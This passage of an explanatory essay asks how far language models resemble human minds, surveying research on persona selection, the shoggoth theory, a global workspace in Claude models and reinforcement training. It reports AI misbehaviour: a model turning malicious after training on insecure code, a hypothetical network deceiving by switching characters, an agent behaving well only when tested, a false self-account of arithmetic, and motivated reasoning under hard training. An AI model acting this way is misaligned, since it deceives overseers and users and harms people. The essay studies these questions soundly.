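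The training-data argument is more plausible for reasoning that people write down. If a model works through 347 × 28 line by line, it reads its earlier lines before writing the next one, so much of the calculation can follow the method taught in school. But Lindsey and colleagues also found cases in which a model's written steps didn't match its internal ones.

### Who took the animals onto the Ark?

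Many of a language model's mistakes differ from ours, as we might expect if its procedures differ too. But *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes some that people share. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer.

A model could have picked up this mistake from articles about the illusion. It could also have made the mistake the way people seem to, by missing the wrong name because Moses and Noah are similar and the rest of the question fits Noah. A model can learn the associations that cause an error from writing that doesn't contain the error.

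Mistakes that people wouldn't usually make may also come from how a model receives text rather than how it reasons. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception. Someone who can count may still miscount the letters on a blurred sign.

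### Can a model learn grammar from strings of words?

Linguists have been arguing about the same issue. In 2025, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that we can learn about human language from language models. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, replied that the models are "useless for linguistics". They hold that the human mind builds a sentence as phrases inside phrases by applying the same operation repeatedly, whereas a language model only analyses the probabilities of words in a sequence.

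Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that children and models learn differently. Children build structures for which they have heard little or no evidence, and they go through stages in which they systematically use constructions that adults around them don't. Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing like these stages in models. They add that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while one data centre needs 70 megawatts for its 100,000 chips. These figures concern the physical material, so we can learn little from them about how either system represents a sentence.

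Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings. Children learn language from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A grammar can also assign probabilities to sentences while building them from nested phrases.

Small networks have trouble with questions such as "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" In a 2018 study, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, other researchers trained networks on the same sentences, but with an objective closer to how language models normally learn, and these networks learned the correct rule, which is based on phrases. The earlier failure therefore wasn't an inevitable result of learning from strings.

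Futrell and Mahowald also cite experiments in which researchers found grammatical structure inside models, changed it, and saw the output change. They say that models represent the kinds of structure linguists have described, as positions and directions in a continuous space. If they are right, a model could share much of the content of human grammar but store it in a form linguists didn't expect. They accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

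### Languages that no child learns

Another test is to see what models learn from text that isn't human. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks rules that all human languages seem to follow. For example, no known language places a verb ending by counting words. In English, the -s is attached to the verb, as in "The dog chases a small grey cat today". If the ending came four words after the verb, the sentence would be "The dog chase a small grey cat -s today".

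In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on English and on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed part or all of it, and some moved verb endings a fixed number of places later in the sentence. The models learned ordinary English best, which suggests that they have some preference for the kind of language people speak.

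Bolhuis and colleagues reject that conclusion, following an analysis by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. The networks did worst on sentences shuffled at random, but random word order has no rules to learn, so it isn't a language. The differences were small or absent for altered versions that did have rules. Two later studies also found little preference for normal language. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on scientific text written backwards did as well as networks trained on normal text. Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the altered version just as easily.

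The result for backwards text is less surprising than it sounds. For any two neighbouring words *a* and *b*, the probability of the pair is

$$P(a,b)=P(a)\,P(b\mid a)=P(b)\,P(a\mid b)$$

where $P(b\mid a)$ is the probability of *b* given *a*. The same holds for a whole text, so a perfect predictor would find it exactly as predictable from the end as from the beginning. Two well-trained networks may therefore do equally well whatever preferences they started with. How quickly they learn from a small amount of text is more informative, which is why Kallini and colleagues compared the networks throughout training.

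The human evidence comes mostly from brain scans. According to Bolhuis and colleagues, when people learn rules that depend on counting words, activity falls in a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for grammar, but this doesn't happen with rules that depend on phrases. The scans show how people process the two kinds of rule, while the experiments on models measure only how well the models learn them. For a closer comparison, researchers could check whether a model handles a counting rule with the same internal features it uses for ordinary grammar.

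On present evidence, networks have at most a weak preference for human-like languages. This fits the training-data argument quite well, because it means their human-like grammar comes mainly from the text they are trained on. It also counts against the idea that networks learn as children do. Futrell and Mahowald may be right about what models learn, and Bolhuis and colleagues may be right about how differently from children they learn it.

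### The assistant as a character

The networks behind chatbots have had more training than GPT-2, and they seem to have personalities. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain this with the persona selection model. In this model, a network learning to predict text also learns to simulate the many kinds of people and characters that appear in it. Later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. When you use a chatbot, you are mostly dealing with this character, and the network is something like its author.

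The theory explains some odd results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages your program is more likely than most to wish you ill. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, presumably because a decent person might write it on request. In another experiment, a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

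Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found a feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and was present before the models were trained as assistants.

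The theory can also explain why the Assistant gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. A helpful person asked how they did the sum would probably describe carrying the 1, so the network produces that answer for the Assistant. The network can therefore produce a human-like character without being human-like itself. Even if the persona selection model is completely right, it supports only the claim that the Assistant resembles humans in what it wants, believes and tends to do, and leaves open how the network produces that resemblance.

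Marks and colleagues explain mistakes that people don't normally make in a way that makes their theory hard to refute. One Claude model, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network tried and failed to portray a consistent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be true, but if human-like behaviour confirms the theory and strange behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal, few observations could count against it.

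### Is something else wearing the mask?

The main rival theory is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network is itself an agent with goals that may be alien to us, and it plays the Assistant for its own reasons. It could stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation.

Some possibilities lie in between. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then deceive people even though neither character would be lying.

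Some observations count against a strong version of the shoggoth theory. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual markers of a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of it. We would expect an agent with its own aims to show them at least occasionally outside conversations, but the models mostly just continue the text.

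But there are exceptions. In one test, a user promises the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favour the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same network before its assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

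The Assistant wasn't speaking here, so a simple portrayal of one character can't fully explain the preference. An agent that shares the Assistant's preferences could be responsible, or the Assistant's traits could have spread to everything the network writes. The test can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same preference.

To decide between the theories, researchers would need to look for a goal that the network pursues but the Assistant does not have. Suppose a network kept steering events towards the same outcome while writing as several different characters, none of whom had any reason to want it. If the features responsible had appeared only during later training, and switching them off removed the goal but left the characters intact, that would be strong evidence for an agent separate from the characters. If changing the features for a character's traits was always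 enough to change what the system pursued, that would favour the persona selection model.

The shoggoth theory would be easier to confirm than to refute, since a cunning agent might behave well whenever it suspected a test. So far, the persona selection model has made more correct predictions. The paper on the model describes the evidence as inconclusive about how much of a system's behaviour it explains.

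### A workspace made of unspoken words

One similarity between language models and people seems to go deeper than character. According to global workspace theory, a well-known theory in neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel outside our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. We can then report it, deliberately keep it in mind, reason with it step by step, and use it for whatever task comes up. The workspace holds only a little information at a time.

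Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models. They started with the ability to report, and searched for internal states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

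Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in that layer at token *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much the last layer changes after a tiny change in the earlier one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging helps distinguish a state that tends to produce the word "Paris", which the model is ready to put into words, from one that leads to "Paris" by accident in a single text.

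This tool lets researchers list the words that the model is closest to saying at any point. When they asked a model to count to five while introspecting deeply, it simply counted, but words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness" appeared in its middle layers.

The states they found also had the other properties of a workspace. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers blocked the workspace, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, blocking the concept "Spanish" in the workspace similarly disrupted explicit reports and flexible reasoning, but not automatic language processing.

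Gurnee and colleagues then used the idea to change a model's behaviour by training it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and blocking the new states in the workspace mostly removed the improvement. This is good evidence that the model reasons with the same states it uses for reports.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory of the brain's workspace, see "several points of close similarity" between the model's workspace and the human one. In the brain, though, signals circulate between regions, and information seems to enter the workspace in a sudden burst of activity. While the model processes a token, information spreads through its layers in one direction, and nobody knows whether anything like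 the burst occurs. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything.

People write about their thoughts, but not about how their brains share information, so a model couldn't have copied a workspace from a description. It might have needed one to predict text in which people report and combine their thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might also have developed one because any system that reasons in steps benefits from storing a result once where many processes can use it. The second explanation would support the shared-problem argument. Researchers could test it by looking for a workspace in a network that didn't learn from human writing, such as the chess program AlphaZero. They would need a new tool, because the current one finds only states that lead to words.

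That limitation may also make the workspace look more human than it is. The tool describes every state with single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it could never display a concept we have no word for. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that comparing the workspace with the rest of a model's activity is a way to investigate how much of that activity can be put into words. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace.

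### Does rewarding correct answers make models less human?

All of this likeness started with imitation, but developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward whatever works. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks we shouldn't count on the likeness lasting, and "An Alien Mind" (6 September 2026) gives two reasons.

Pachocki writes that we can't assume a model will extend human principles to new situations as we would, because it comes from a process so unlike the one behind a human mind. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't show that the model's mind is alien. Different origins can lead to similar results, as they do when birds and mammals build similar brain circuits by different routes.

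Pachocki's other reason is that training pressure can change how a model reasons. Developers can make a model behave well by drawing on the best of what it learned from human text, for example through persona selection. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn "to reason in a motivated way", adjusting its decent-sounding thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

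The example shows that training can weaken a model's good character, but motivated reasoning is a very human failing, so it doesn't make the model less like us. More worrying for the training-data argument, Pachocki says that models are getting much better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Human methods have the most influence on the written steps, and without those steps a model can work quite differently, as it did when adding 36 and 59.

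The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models...* reports that Pachocki made a more modest claim in an interview with *Nature*, saying only that models do reason, though not necessarily in the way people do.

Evidence is mixed on how much later training changes a model. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than 1% of the features in a trained assistant were new. In another, models struggled to learn codes and ciphers that were rare in their original text, which suggests that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. But small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Marks and colleagues also say that their theory didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training. They describe this as an intuition, and it concerns assistants' behavior,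 which could stay the same even if the underlying reasoning changed.

They expect the link to weaken most if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Mathematics is an intermediate case because people have written a great deal of it, but a proof-checking program will accept any correct proof, however strange.

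Researchers could measure a model's drift from human thinking by saving copies of it at intervals while it trains on problems with checkable answers, and giving every copy the same tests. The kinds of mistakes that remain would be more revealing than a decline in human biases, such as the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. A course in logic can reduce that bias in people too, without making their thinking less human. If the later copies made fewer mistakes, but still the ones that good human students make, they would be getting better at thinking as we do. Training would be moving them away from human thinking if a growing share of their remaining mistakes were ones that no student makes.
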